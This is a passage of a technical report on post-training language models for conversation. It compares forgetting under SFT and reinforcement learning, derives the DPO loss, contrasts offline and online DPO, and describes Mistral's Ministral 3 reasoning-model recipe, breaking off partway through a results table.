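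A base model has no chat training to forget, however, so a better test of forgetting starts from a finished chat model. The results there favour reinforcement learning more clearly. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen chat models on one task at a time and measured the average drop in score on the others, which included mathematics and safety tests. When they taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to play Countdown, an arithmetic game, SFT raised its Countdown score by 25.5 points but lowered its average on the other tasks by 36.4. GRPO raised its Countdown score by 60.4 points with no average drop on the other tasks. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average drop was 29.2 points with SFT and zero with GRPO.

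Chen and colleagues then traced GRPO's low forgetting to on-policy training, in which the model trains on its own current output. Removing the penalty for drifting from the starting model made little difference in most cases. Replacing GRPO with REINFORCE, an older algorithm without GRPO's advantage calculation, slowed learning, but the model still forgot little. SFT could get most of the same protection if the model generated new examples for itself at the start of each pass, but examples collected once from the starting model were not enough.

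Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, explain this by how far each method moves the model. They measure the distance between the old distribution of replies $p$ and the new one $q$ by KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_y q(y)\,\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

Suppose a model asked for 27 + 48 writes "75" half of the time, "The answer is 75" a tenth of the time, and something wrong otherwise. If training keeps only the correct replies in their existing proportions, the model then writes "75" five times in six and the full sentence once in six. Its KL divergence from the starting model is ln(1/0.6), or about 0.51. If SFT instead trains the starting model to copy a teacher that always writes the full sentence, the divergence is ln(1/0.1), or about 2.30. Both trained models are always right, but the one that copied the teacher has more than four times the divergence from the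 starting model.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that keeping only a model's correct samples gives the always-correct distribution closest to the model's original one, and that under simplifying conditions reinforcement learning ends at the closest solution the model can represent. In their experiments, the distance between the old and new distributions on the new task predicted forgetting on old tasks, though they measured it in the opposite direction from the proof, from the old distribution to the new. A quadratic curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting for a small image-recognition network and 71% for language models. They also built an ideal set of SFT labels for the small network, as close as possible to what it already produced, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. The harm therefore comes from imitating text that is far from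 what the model would have written, rather than from imitation itself.

Chen and colleagues found that distance from the original model does not always predict forgetting in their setting, so the law may be less general than it looks. Both groups agree that training on on-policy data reduces forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues also tested SimPO, a preference method related to DPO, on answers from outside sources, and it caused about as much forgetting as SFT. A preference stage can therefore cause forgetting if it trains on another model's answers.

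A wider survey found less forgetting than these experiments might suggest. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared almost 30 models with their starting checkpoints on 12 public benchmarks. The study counted questions that went from right to wrong, with a correction for lucky guesses, because gains on some questions can offset losses on others in an average score. Reasoning training on base models caused little forgetting in most subjects, but more in general knowledge and a lot in questions about culture. On chat models, small reasoning datasets had little effect, and large ones had mixed effects that no single factor explained. The benchmarks are multiple-choice tests of knowledge, so they cannot show whether a model's replies became curt or confusing.

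Forgetting therefore plausibly explains why chat models get worse at conversation when they learn to reason by copying another model's traces. It explains the effect of RLVR less well, and it does not explain the weakest models in the earlier comparisons, DeepSeek's 7B, 8B and 14B distilled models. Those started from base models, so they had no chat training to lose.

### Reasoning habits in ordinary replies

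An experiment by Mistral shows reasoning habits carrying over directly into chat. To make its Ministral 3 chat models work through problems at greater length, Mistral mixed varying amounts of long reasoning traces into their SFT data, along with system prompts written for the purpose. *Ministral 3* reports that a larger share of traces raised science and mathematics test scores, but also led to "excessive reflection, internal monologues and backtracking behavior", which Mistral considered unnatural in a general-purpose chat model.

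In the example Mistral prints, the model answers a competition problem about number bases. It begins "Okay, let's try to solve this problem step by step", interrupts itself more than once with "Wait", tries another method, and reaches the correct answer, 70. But a chat model has no separate reasoning trace, so the user has to read all the working to find the answer.

This is good evidence that the habit exists, but weaker evidence about how much it harms conversation. Mistral gives no chat scores for the experiment, and its one example is a mathematics problem, where some working is welcome. Mistral also doesn't show how much of the monologue reaches the user when a model writes its reasoning in a separate section.

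In a test outside mathematics, Huan and colleagues asked their models for an email telling a boss that the writer is quitting, with a title in double angular brackets. They then checked which words in each reply the base model would have ranked differently. The model trained by GRPO had 14 such words, including "formally" and the brackets. The model trained on traces had 158, including "Hmm", "Alternatively" and "Wait" many times over. Most of these words probably belong to the trace, where they are harmless to a reader, but they show that the model now treats an email as a problem to solve.

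Ren and colleagues' data allow a cleaner test because they made a second version of their mathematics dataset with the same questions and final solutions but no reasoning traces. They scored AlpacaEval replies with a reward model, and only the differences between its scores are meaningful.

| Base model | Before training | Trained with traces | Trained without traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.53 | 1.42 | 2.11 |
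| Qwen3-8B | −0.13 | 0.92 | 1.85 |
| InternLM2.5-20B | −0.84 | 0.93 | 1.23 |

All three models gave better replies and followed instructions better when they trained without the traces. In mathematics they did better with the traces. Qwen3-14B, for example, scored 66.0 on AIME 2024 with them and 17.0 without. The traces teach reasoning but seem to hold back some of the improvement in chat. Chat still improved here too, since every model that trained on traces beat its base model on AlpacaEval.

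The habit is not permanent either. Once Bhaskar and colleagues trained their small models with a reward model that scored their replies, the models generally chatted better with a reasoning trace than without one. A trace seems to hurt conversation mainly when training doesn't reward the model for turning it into a good reply.

### The preference training that reasoning models skip

Developers often build a chat model and a reasoning model from the same pretrained checkpoint, so the reasoning model inherits none of the chat model's later training. In the Ministral 3 family, each chat model goes through SFT and then online DPO, which trains it on pairs of its own answers ranked by a reward model. *Ministral 3* states that reasoning training starts from the pretrained checkpoint rather than the one trained with online DPO.

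The reasoning models did receive some training in conversation. Their SFT data included general dialogue. The first part of their reinforcement learning used mathematics, code and visual problems. The second used a broader set of prompts, including general chat, and a judge model graded each reply against a list of criteria, with the share met as the reward. Mistral still found that the models lagged in conversation, and only then applied online DPO. This suggests that preference training supplies something that dialogue examples and criteria-based rewards don't, or that the reasoning models had too little of either. Starting a reasoning model from the finished chat checkpoint would have tested this directly, but Mistral reports no such model.

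Experiments on Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, show how much a missing ingredient can matter. While choosing SFT data for the reasoning versions, the developers trained a model on 100,000 examples from a reasoning dataset, then trained others with up to 100,000 further examples of one kind. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives these results:

| SFT data | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | MATH |
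|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning examples only | 19.0 | 35.7 | 74.6 |
| plus real conversations | 38.5 | 48.8 | 74.0 |
| plus instructions with checkable constraints | 34.2 | 70.4 | 74.5 |
| plus safety examples | 33.0 | 40.9 | 74.2 |

Adding conversations doubled the AlpacaEval score and left mathematics scores about the same. The score on one coding test fell from 35.4 to 28.7, while the score on another rose from 34.7 to 38.4. Even safety examples improved chat a good deal, so a model trained only on reasoning problems seems to benefit from almost any practice with other requests. DPO then raised AlpacaEval scores further, from 43.9 to 50.6 for the 7B reasoning model and from 69.1 to 78.6 for the 32B model.

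Chat data does not always help, though. When Yin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset, its AlpacaEval score fell from 4.3 to 2.6 and its MATH500 score from 71.6 to 46.2. Training with a reward model on the same number of chat prompts raised the AlpacaEval score to 61.2, so what the model learns from conversations evidently matters more than whether it is trained on any.

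### Never taught, or taught and lost?

Most of the evidence so far comes from base models, which have not yet learned conversational skill and so cannot lose it. To find out whether reasoning training destroys that skill, a researcher has to measure it before and after reinforcement learning in a model that already has it.

Yin and colleagues trained a small chat model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with RLVR on mathematics. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 20.8 to 23.3 and its Arena-Hard score from 26.0 to 27.2. Training the same starting model on chat prompts with a reward model raised the scores to 35.1 and 45.9, so the model had room for much larger gains than RLVR on mathematics produced. Bhaskar and colleagues' short training runs on mathematics also left chat scores nearly unchanged.

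Olmo 3 is the clearest case of loss. The 32B reasoning model went through SFT and DPO before reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* reports its scores at each stage, including a continued run that the developers released as Olmo 3.1.

| Stage | AlpacaEval 2 | IFBench | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 69.1 | 37.0 | 66.2 |
| DPO | 78.6 | 34.4 | 70.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, 750 steps | 74.2 | 47.6 | 72.5 |
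| Reinforcement learning, 2,300 steps | 69.1 | 68.1 | 78.1 |

DPO added 9.5 points on AlpacaEval, and reinforcement learning then erased the entire gain. Scores on this test typically vary by a little over one point between runs, so the loss is unlikely to be due to chance. The loss also grew as training continued, which is consistent with slow drift. On-policy training may cause less forgetting per step but still allow losses over thousands of steps.

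However, Olmo's reinforcement learning covered instruction following as well as mathematics and code. The score on IFBench's checkable constraints nearly doubled over the same steps in which the model lost its chat gains. Perhaps learning to satisfy literal constraints made its replies less pleasant to read, in which case the training on verifiable mathematics did not cause the loss. The developers did not test this by training a version on mathematics alone. Reinforcement learning also did not lower the 7B model's chat score, which rose from 50.6 after DPO to 52.1.

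Magistral Medium may also have lost conversational ability in training. Arena's voters rank it well below the chat model it came from, though its layout instructions could account for part of the drop.

The better explanation for most of the models here is that they were never taught conversation. It fits the ones that start from a base model, and Yin and colleagues' experiment supports it directly by showing that conversation improves under RLVR and then levels off. The missing preference stage is largely the same explanation, because RLVR does not teach conversation and the developer has left out the training that would. Spillover from the trace also contributes, but probably less, at least where the model keeps its trace separate from the reply. Forgetting matters most for chat models trained to copy another model's traces.

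The evidence that models learn conversational skill and then lose it is stronger for larger models with higher starting scores. The clearest loss appeared in a large model that went through a long run of reinforcement learning after successful preference training. The chat models that lost nothing were smaller and started from lower scores, and those trained on mathematics alone had much shorter runs. No experiment has yet varied model size, starting quality and length of training separately, so it is still unknown which of them determines whether the skill survives.

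## How does direct preference optimisation work, and how is it applied to a model that reasons first?

Developers who add a preference stage after reinforcement learning want to improve the model's replies without damaging its reasoning. DPO addresses both aims with one formula, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives from the RLHF objective. The short derivation shows what protects the reasoning and the limits of that protection.

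### From a reward to a loss

Start with RLHF, including the penalty for drift:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it.

For a single prompt, the KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the model's own replies. Dividing everything by $\beta$ and switching the sign turns the problem into a minimisation:

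$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\right]$$

The next step folds the reward into the reference model by defining a new distribution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The expression to minimise is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. Training cannot change $\log Z(x)$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. So the best possible model is $\pi^*$, which is the reference model with each reply's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescaled.

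Suppose the reference model gives a curt reply 90% of the time and a clear one 10% of the time, and their rewards are 0 and 1. With $\beta$ at 1, the best model gives the clear reply 23% of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.5 the share is 45%, and at 0.1 it is over 99.9%.

Nobody can use this solution directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every reply the model could possibly write. RLHF gets around the sum by sampling replies and reinforcing the good ones. Rafailov and colleagues instead solved the equation for the reward:

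$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model, which is also used to turn votes into leaderboard ratings, links rewards to preferences. It puts the probability that a person prefers reply $y_w$ to reply $y_l$ at $\sigma(r_w-r_l)$, where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the replies' rewards and $\sigma(m)=1/(1+e^{-m})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Both replies answer the same prompt, so the term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same in both rewards and cancels, leaving only probabilities that a developer can compute.

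The last step puts the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the unknown $\pi^*$ and looks for the weights that make the recorded preferences most probable. For one pair, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(m),\qquad m=\beta\,\big[\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)\big],\qquad \rho(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

The log-ratio $\rho(y)$ measures how much more likely reply $y$ to this prompt has become than it was under the reference model. The margin $m$ is the difference between two implied rewards, each of them $\beta$ times a log-ratio. Rafailov and colleagues prove that rewards of this form can represent any reward function up to a term that depends only on the prompt, which changes neither the preferences nor the best model.

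Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has so far raised the log-probability of the preferred reply by 2 and lowered that of the rejected reply by 3. The preferred reply is now about 7.4 times as likely as under the reference model, and the rejected reply about a twentieth as likely. The margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, which implies a probability of 0.62 that a person would choose the preferred reply over the rejected one. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, or 0.47. Before training, both log-ratios were zero and the loss was ln 2, or 0.69.

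The gradient shows what each update does:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

Training raises the log-probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ scales each update by the probability that the model still gives to the wrong ordering, 0.38 in the example, so a pair in the wrong order gets a large update and a pair already correctly ordered by a wide margin gets a small one. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a model without this weighting, it summarised a forum post by writing "when" over and over.

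The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 give the same loss as +2 and −3, but in the first case the model has become less likely to write either reply. The lost probability goes to replies outside the pair, which nobody has judged.

### What the reference model protects

Rafailov and colleagues normally use the model after SFT as the reference. When preference training follows reinforcement learning, the same recipe uses a copy of the reinforcement-learning checkpoint. Mistral does not name its reference model or its $\beta$ in *Ministral 3*, but it starts online DPO from that checkpoint, so the reference is probably a copy of it. With this reference, every log-ratio starts at zero, and the penalty keeps the new model close to the one that learned to reason.

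$\beta$ controls how closely the model is held to the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarising. At 0.1, a margin of 1 requires the two log-ratios to differ by 10, which changes the relative probability of the replies by a factor of about 22,000. If the whole change falls on one 300-token reply, each token's probability changes by about 3% on average. A model can come to prefer a different style of reply through many such small changes.

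The protection is also indirect. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the KL constraint enters only implicitly, through the reference model. The loss compares probabilities only on the replies in the training pairs. If all the prompts are requests for emails and holiday plans, the loss does not measure changes in how the model solves equations. The model keeps its mathematical ability to the extent that the chat updates do not alter the relevant weights. Including mathematics prompts would give more direct protection, but Mistral does not describe the mix of prompts in its preference stage.

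### Stale pairs and fresh pairs

Rafailov and colleagues designed DPO to train on a fixed dataset of comparisons. This offline training takes little compute, but Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out a drawback in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*. Another model has often written the replies in the dataset, so they may differ from the trained model's replies from the start, and the difference grows as training changes the model.

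Suppose reinforcement learning has left a model in the habit of opening its replies with "Wait". If the preference pairs were written by an ordinary chat model, none of them contain this opening, so training on them doesn't directly discourage it, though it may fade as the model changes in other ways. Pairs sampled from the current model include the opening as often as the model produces it. When only one reply in a pair opens this way and the other is preferred, training can discourage the habit directly.

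Guo and colleagues therefore sample the pairs during training. At each step, the current model writes two replies to a prompt, a larger language model picks the better one, and the ordinary DPO loss updates the weights. The larger model compares each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the reply that comes first.

Researchers compared offline and online DPO on PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model. On summaries of forum posts, offline DPO began to overfit after about 3,500 steps, while online DPO kept improving. Human raters preferred the online model's summaries in 64% of comparisons and the offline model's in 8%, and called the rest ties. On prompts that test helpfulness, the split was 59% to 20%. However, offline DPO learned from human judgments collected in advance, while online DPO learned from the judgments of the much larger PaLM 2-L, so training on newly generated responses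 may not explain the whole difference.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner comparison in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, used the same source of rewards for every method, and varied how often they gave the latest weights to the copy of the model that writes the replies. They trained separate models for mathematics, where a program checked the answers, and for chat, where a reward model scored the replies.

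| Training | Model that writes the replies | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | | 47.4 | 27.3 | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | starting model | 53.7 | 53.2 | 39.4 |
| Semi-online DPO | copy refreshed every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 | 61.1 |
| Online DPO | current model | 58.7 | 83.1 | 62.8 |
| GRPO | current model | 58.1 | 75.2 | 59.1 |

Offline DPO finished 30 points behind online DPO on AlpacaEval, even though its pairs came from the starting model itself. With GPT-4o as a second judge, the gap was 22 points. As the model changed during training, the offline pairs became less representative of its responses. The chat runs also used only 1,000 prompts over 1,500 steps, so the offline run trained on the same pairs repeatedly, which probably widened the gap. Generating pairs with a copy of the model updated every ten steps worked almost as well as updating the copy at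 every step, so the pairs need to be recent but don't have to come from the current model.

Preference training can change a model a great deal. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites a run at Anthropic in which the average ratio between the trained model's probabilities and the starting model's exceeded $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion. A dataset sampled from the starting model would hardly ever contain the replies that such a trained model typically gives.

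Fresh pairs are also useful after reinforcement learning because, as Chen and colleagues found, training on a model's own output tends to cause less forgetting than training on text from other sources. They don't remove every mismatch, though. Guo and colleagues point out that a reward model has learned from older replies, so its scores may be least reliable on whatever is new in the model it is scoring.

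### Mistral's version

For each prompt, Mistral samples two replies from the current model at a temperature of 0.7, which makes the sampling less random than using the model's probabilities unchanged. For example, a token with a 60% probability and a single alternative at 40% comes up 64% of the time. The two replies are therefore a little more typical of the model than they would otherwise be, and probably a little more alike.

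A pairwise reward model then reads the conversation and both replies and predicts which one people would prefer. Mistral trained its model by SFT on comparisons but gives few details. Dong and colleagues build such a model by fine-tuning a language model to answer "A" or "B", shuffling the order of the replies so that position carries no information. The prediction is the probability of "A" divided by the combined probability of "A" and "B". They also trained a reward model that scores each reply separately, starting from the same Llama model and using the same data. On a test of reward models, the pairwise version was more accurate on reasoning (94.7% against 86.4%) and about equal on ordinary chat (98.3% against 99.4%).

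Standard DPO would keep only the name of the winner. Mistral's loss is two-sided and weights each reply by its probability of being preferred. *Ministral 3* prints no formula, but the most natural reading of the description is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}}=-p\,\log\sigma(m)-(1-p)\,\log\sigma(-m)$$

where $p$ is the reward model's probability that the first reply is better, and $m$ is the margin of the first reply over the second. With $p$ at 0.8 and the earlier margin of 0.5, the loss is 0.57 instead of 0.47. The bigger difference appears as the margin grows. In the table, the push is the slope of the loss with its sign reversed, so a positive push widens the margin and a negative one narrows it.

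| Margin | Implied preference | Loss, winner only | Push, winner only | Loss, p = 0.8 | Push, p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.65 | −0.15 |

With a winner-only label, training never stops pushing the two replies apart, though the push weakens as the margin grows. With the soft label, the push stops at a margin of ln 4, or about 1.39, where the implied preference equals 0.8, and beyond that margin training pulls the replies back together. This is useful when further training could damage a model's reasoning. If two replies are almost equally good, $p$ is close to 0.5 and the model barely has to change, whereas a winner-only label would push them apart as hard as if one were clearly better.

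The stopping point is accurate only if $p$ is, and Mistral calibrates $p$ by adjusting the reward model's temperature. Replies that the model gives an 80% chance of winning should win about 80% of the time. Suppose an overconfident reward model gives a reply a 0.95 chance of winning when the true chance is 0.81. Training would then continue to a margin of 2.94 instead of 1.47. Dividing the reward model's log-odds by 2 would correct the error.

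Mistral also rescales the loss so that it depends less on $\beta$, but again gives no formula. $\beta$ multiplies the whole gradient, so raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the first step five times as large. Dividing the loss by $\beta$ is one way to remove that effect, so that a developer could choose how far the model may drift without also changing how fast it learns at the start.

If a reply falls into an endless loop, Mistral automatically counts it as the loser. This rule depends on online sampling, because an offline dataset is unlikely to contain the loops that the current model produces. Mistral also lets the model run its tools while it writes, which improved its tool use.

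Mistral states that online DPO beat both SFT and offline DPO for its Ministral 3 chat models, but it gives no figures. *Voxtral* (Liu, Ehrenberg and colleagues, 2025), Mistral's paper on two speech models, gives figures for an earlier use of the method at a temperature of 0.5. A judge model graded the larger model's answers about recordings at 4.16 out of 5 after SFT, 4.19 after offline DPO and 4.38 after online DPO. But even a modest preference stage can weaken a skill the model already had. The larger model's error rate in transcribing short English recordings rose from 6.31% to 6.50%, and Mistral kept the SFT version as the default release. The smaller model gained 0.16 on the same scale with almost no change in transcription, and Mistral released the online DPO version.

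### Judging the reply without its trace

For the Ministral 3 reasoning models, Mistral's only change was to remove the reasoning trace from each sample before the reward model scored it, so the reward model compared only what a user would read.

The idea appeared earlier in Thought Preference Optimization (TPO), the method used in *Thinking LLMs* (Wu and colleagues, 2024). Wu and colleagues wanted to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model, to think before answering any kind of request. They had no examples of good thinking for the model to imitate and no judge that could assess its thinking. Their goal was better replies, so they scored only the replies.

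Each round of TPO uses 5,000 new instructions and goes as follows.

1. A prompt tells the model to write its thoughts, then a fixed phrase or marker, then its response. The model writes eight such outputs for each instruction.
2. A program cuts off the thoughts, and a judge model scores the responses.
3. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring outputs become a pair, with their thoughts put back.
4. DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the resulting model writes the outputs for the next round.

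Before training, telling the model to think first lowered its AlpacaEval score from 24.9 to about 17. After three rounds of training, the thinking model scored 52.5, while a copy trained the same way without thoughts scored 48.4 at best. On Arena-Hard, the thinking model finished at 37.3 and the copy at 33.0. Training that judged only the replies was therefore enough to make thinking slightly helpful instead of harmful. Wu and colleagues also tried adding a term that stops DPO from lowering the probability of the preferred output, but it made almost no difference.

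Mathematical accuracy fell, however. When instructed to output only the number, the original model solved 69.7% of the school-level problems in GSM8K. The copy trained without thoughts solved 51.3%, and the thinking models did worse. Only 2.2% of the training instructions concerned mathematics. DPO penalises movement away from a reference model, but this evidently did not protect a skill that few prompts used. Llama-3 was a chat model with no long reasoning training, so the loss may be different for a model just trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics.

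A judge that sees only the reply also misses conflicts between the reply and the trace. In one example from Wu and colleagues, the model has to name the smallest breed of dog. In its trace, it settles on the Chihuahua and gives the breed's height as 15 to 23 cm. Its reply adds that exceptional dogs reach "a mere 10 inches (25 cm)", which is above that range.

### Does the loss include the trace?

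Removing the trace for scoring does not settle whether it takes part in training. A model writes the trace $z$ and then the reply $y$, and the log-probability of the whole output is a sum:

$$\log\pi_\theta(z,y\mid x)=\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)+\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,z)$$

TPO uses both terms. A developer could also drop the first term and train the model only on the reply, given the trace before it. Mistral does not say which approach it uses. The only change it names for reasoning models is in what it sends to the reward model, which suggests that the loss still covers both the trace and the reply.

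If the loss includes the trace, the trace can easily supply most of the log-ratio, even when each of its tokens changes much less than each reply token. For example, if the trace has 5,000 tokens and the reply has 300, a change of 0.001 in the log-probability of each trace token adds up to 5, while a change of 0.01 in each reply token adds up to only 3.

Training can then reinforce the wrong part of the output. Suppose a model produces a long, unfocused trace, makes a mistake, recovers, and ends with a friendly and helpful reply. If that reply wins, training raises the probability of the entire output, including the mistake. If a short, sound trace leads to a curt reply that loses, that trace becomes less likely. These errors should average out over many pairs, provided that better traces usually lead to better replies. That assumption is safe in mathematics, where a wrong step tends to spoil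 the answer, but less safe in conversation, where people may like a warm reply even if the reasoning before it was confused.

Some evidence suggests that DPO can locate a fault inside a long output. *Improve Vision Language Model Chain-of-thought Reasoning* (2024) trained a model that reads images on pairs of reasoning chains, then calculated each token's implied reward from the probabilities under the trained and original models. Where a response misread "Lamb" as "Beef" on a chart, the implied reward for that mistake was strongly negative. In the examples shown, the trained model was most sensitive to the first error in a response. These examples were selected from tasks with right answers, so they are weak evidence about traces for open-ended chat.

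Leaving the trace out of the loss would avoid misplaced credit and probably do less harm to the model's reasoning. The trace would still change, but only as a side effect, because the same weights produce the trace and the reply. Training would therefore not directly correct faults in the trace, such as a plan based on a misreading of the user's request or a trace that never ends.

### Unfinished traces and longer output

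If a reasoning trace reaches the length limit, there is no reply to score. Mistral raised its limit from 32,000 to 80,000 tokens during reinforcement learning because enough attempts were reaching it. In TPO, outputs that the program could not split into thoughts and response were used as the rejected response in a preference pair. They usually made up no more than 10% of the rejected examples in a round.

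Mistral's rule against endless loops deals with part of the same problem, but Mistral does not explain how its preference stage treats a long trace that is still making progress rather than looping. If unfinished traces always lose the preference comparison, the model learns to stop sooner. This suits a user who wants help with an email but may hurt performance on a problem that takes 60,000 tokens to solve.

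Preference training can also make output longer. Many judges and reward models favour long replies, and Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that the DPO loss adds a further bias. The probability of a reply is a product of token probabilities, so it shrinks as the reply gets longer. They show that the loss is more sensitive to the probability of the less likely reply, which is usually the longer one. Training therefore strongly favours the long reply when it is the preferred one, but when the short reply is preferred, training mainly makes the long one less likely and does little to make the short one more likely.

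That argument is based on slopes with respect to the probability of a whole reply. But training adjusts the model's parameters, and in the gradient from Rafailov and colleagues, the log-probabilities of the two replies carry equal weight. The explanation may simply be that a log-ratio adds up small changes over all the tokens, so a longer reply offers more places to widen the margin.

The remedy of Liu and colleagues works under either explanation. Their length-desensitised version, LD-DPO, counts the tokens that both replies have room for in full and discounts the rest of the longer one:

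$$\log\hat\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{i\le \ell}\log p_i+\alpha\sum_{i>\ell}\log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ given the text before it, and $\ell$ is the length of the shorter reply. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 gives ordinary DPO, and setting it to 0 removes the effect of tokens beyond the first $\ell$. At 0.3, 200 such tokens count as 60. Across three families of ordinary language models, LD-DPO produced replies 10% to 40% shorter than DPO did.

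LD-DPO's length discount had a smaller effect on a reasoning model. Tian, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Potential of Offline RL for Reasoning in LLMs*, applied DPO and LD-DPO to DeepDistill-32B, which had learned to reason by SFT on DeepSeek-R1's output, using offline preference pairs that R1 had written. Across five benchmarks, the model's average output grew from 6,273 tokens to 7,839 with DPO and to 7,444 with LD-DPO at an $\alpha$ of 0.3, so the discount removed only about a quarter of the growth. The data also encouraged length, since the preferred answers averaged about 25,100 characters and the rejected ones about 22,700. Instruction following on IFEval fell from 72.8 to 59.7 with DPO but rose to 74.5 with LD-DPO.

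If LD-DPO treats the trace and the reply as one sequence, it can reduce the weight of the reply, because the reply comes last. Suppose the preferred output consists of a 5,000-token trace and a 300-token reply, and the rejected output has 4,000 tokens in all. Every token after the 4,000th is weighted at 30%, including the entire preferred reply, which is the only part a judge would have scored. Applying the reduced weight to the trace and the reply separately would avoid this.

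A developer can also control length when choosing the winners. Wu and colleagues put the judge's scores and the response lengths on a common scale and subtracted a multiple of the length from the score. Responses hardly grew, and over four rounds the thoughts, which were hidden from the judge, shrank by 61% with a general prompt for thinking and by 30% with a more detailed one. Guo and colleagues told their annotator to prefer shorter replies, which cut the average from about 120 tokens to about 40, and the replies were still better than the SFT model's. Mistral lists no length correction among its changes to DPO, so anything limiting length in the Ministral 3 reasoning models has to come from the reward model's preferences and the rule against loops.

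## What did the Ministral 3 experiment find?

Mistral applied online DPO to reasoning models of three sizes and compared each model before and after. The two larger models improved substantially on chat benchmarks. The smallest showed no significant gain on public benchmarks but did better in Mistral's in-house human evaluation. *Ministral 3* describes the experiment in one paragraph, a chart and a footnote, and the paragraph is easy to misread.

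### How Mistral trained the reasoning models

The Ministral 3 family has models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters (3B, 8B and 14B). At each size, Mistral released a base model, an Instruct model for chat and a Reasoning model. It made each base model from a larger one, starting with the 24B Mistral Small 3.1. To make the 14B model, Mistral pruned Mistral Small 3.1, removing less important parts of the network, and trained the result to match the original's next-token probabilities. It then pruned an intermediate version of the 14B model to make the 8B, and an intermediate version of the 8B to make the 3B.

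The last part of pretraining extends the context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once, from about 16,000 to about 262,000 tokens. Reasoning training starts from that checkpoint and has four steps.

1. **SFT.** Mistral mixes short examples from its general data with long reasoning traces. The traces cover mathematics, coding, images and tool use, but also general dialogue, instruction following and several languages. Mistral filters out badly formatted or repetitive traces and those that switch language when they shouldn't.
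2. **GRPO on technical problems.** The model works on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. Mistral filters the problems as it did for Magistral.
3. **GRPO on general prompts.** These include ordinary chat, instruction following and open-ended reasoning. A judge model grades each reply against a rubric, a list of separate criteria written for the prompt.
4. **Online DPO.** A reward model compares pairs of the model's own replies, with the reasoning traces removed.

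The models had already trained on dialogue twice before the fourth step, online DPO. Mistral reports that the third step, which used rubrics, improved general chat and instruction following while maintaining or sometimes raising scores on technical benchmarks. The models still lagged in conversation, so Mistral added online DPO.

A gap could remain because a rubric's reward is only the share of criteria that a reply meets. Suppose a user wants an email turning down a wedding invitation, and the rubric has five criteria, such as whether the email declines clearly and whether it congratulates the couple. A reply that meets four of them earns 0.8 and one that meets three earns 0.6, so GRPO favours the first. But two replies that meet all five both earn 1.0, even if one is warm and the other reads like a form letter. A rubric can include a broad criterion, such as Mistral's example of "response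 quality", but two replies of quite different quality may both pass it. A reward model that compares the replies directly can still rank the warm one higher.

This is only a plausible account, because Mistral did not investigate why the gap remained. It also does not say how large the gap was or which models its reasoning models lagged behind, though the Instruct models of the same sizes are the obvious comparison.

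### What changed after online DPO

The results differ by model size:

| Model | Chat benchmarks | In-house human evaluation | Version released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | substantial gains on all | no result given | after online DPO |
| 8B | substantial gains on all | no result given | after online DPO |
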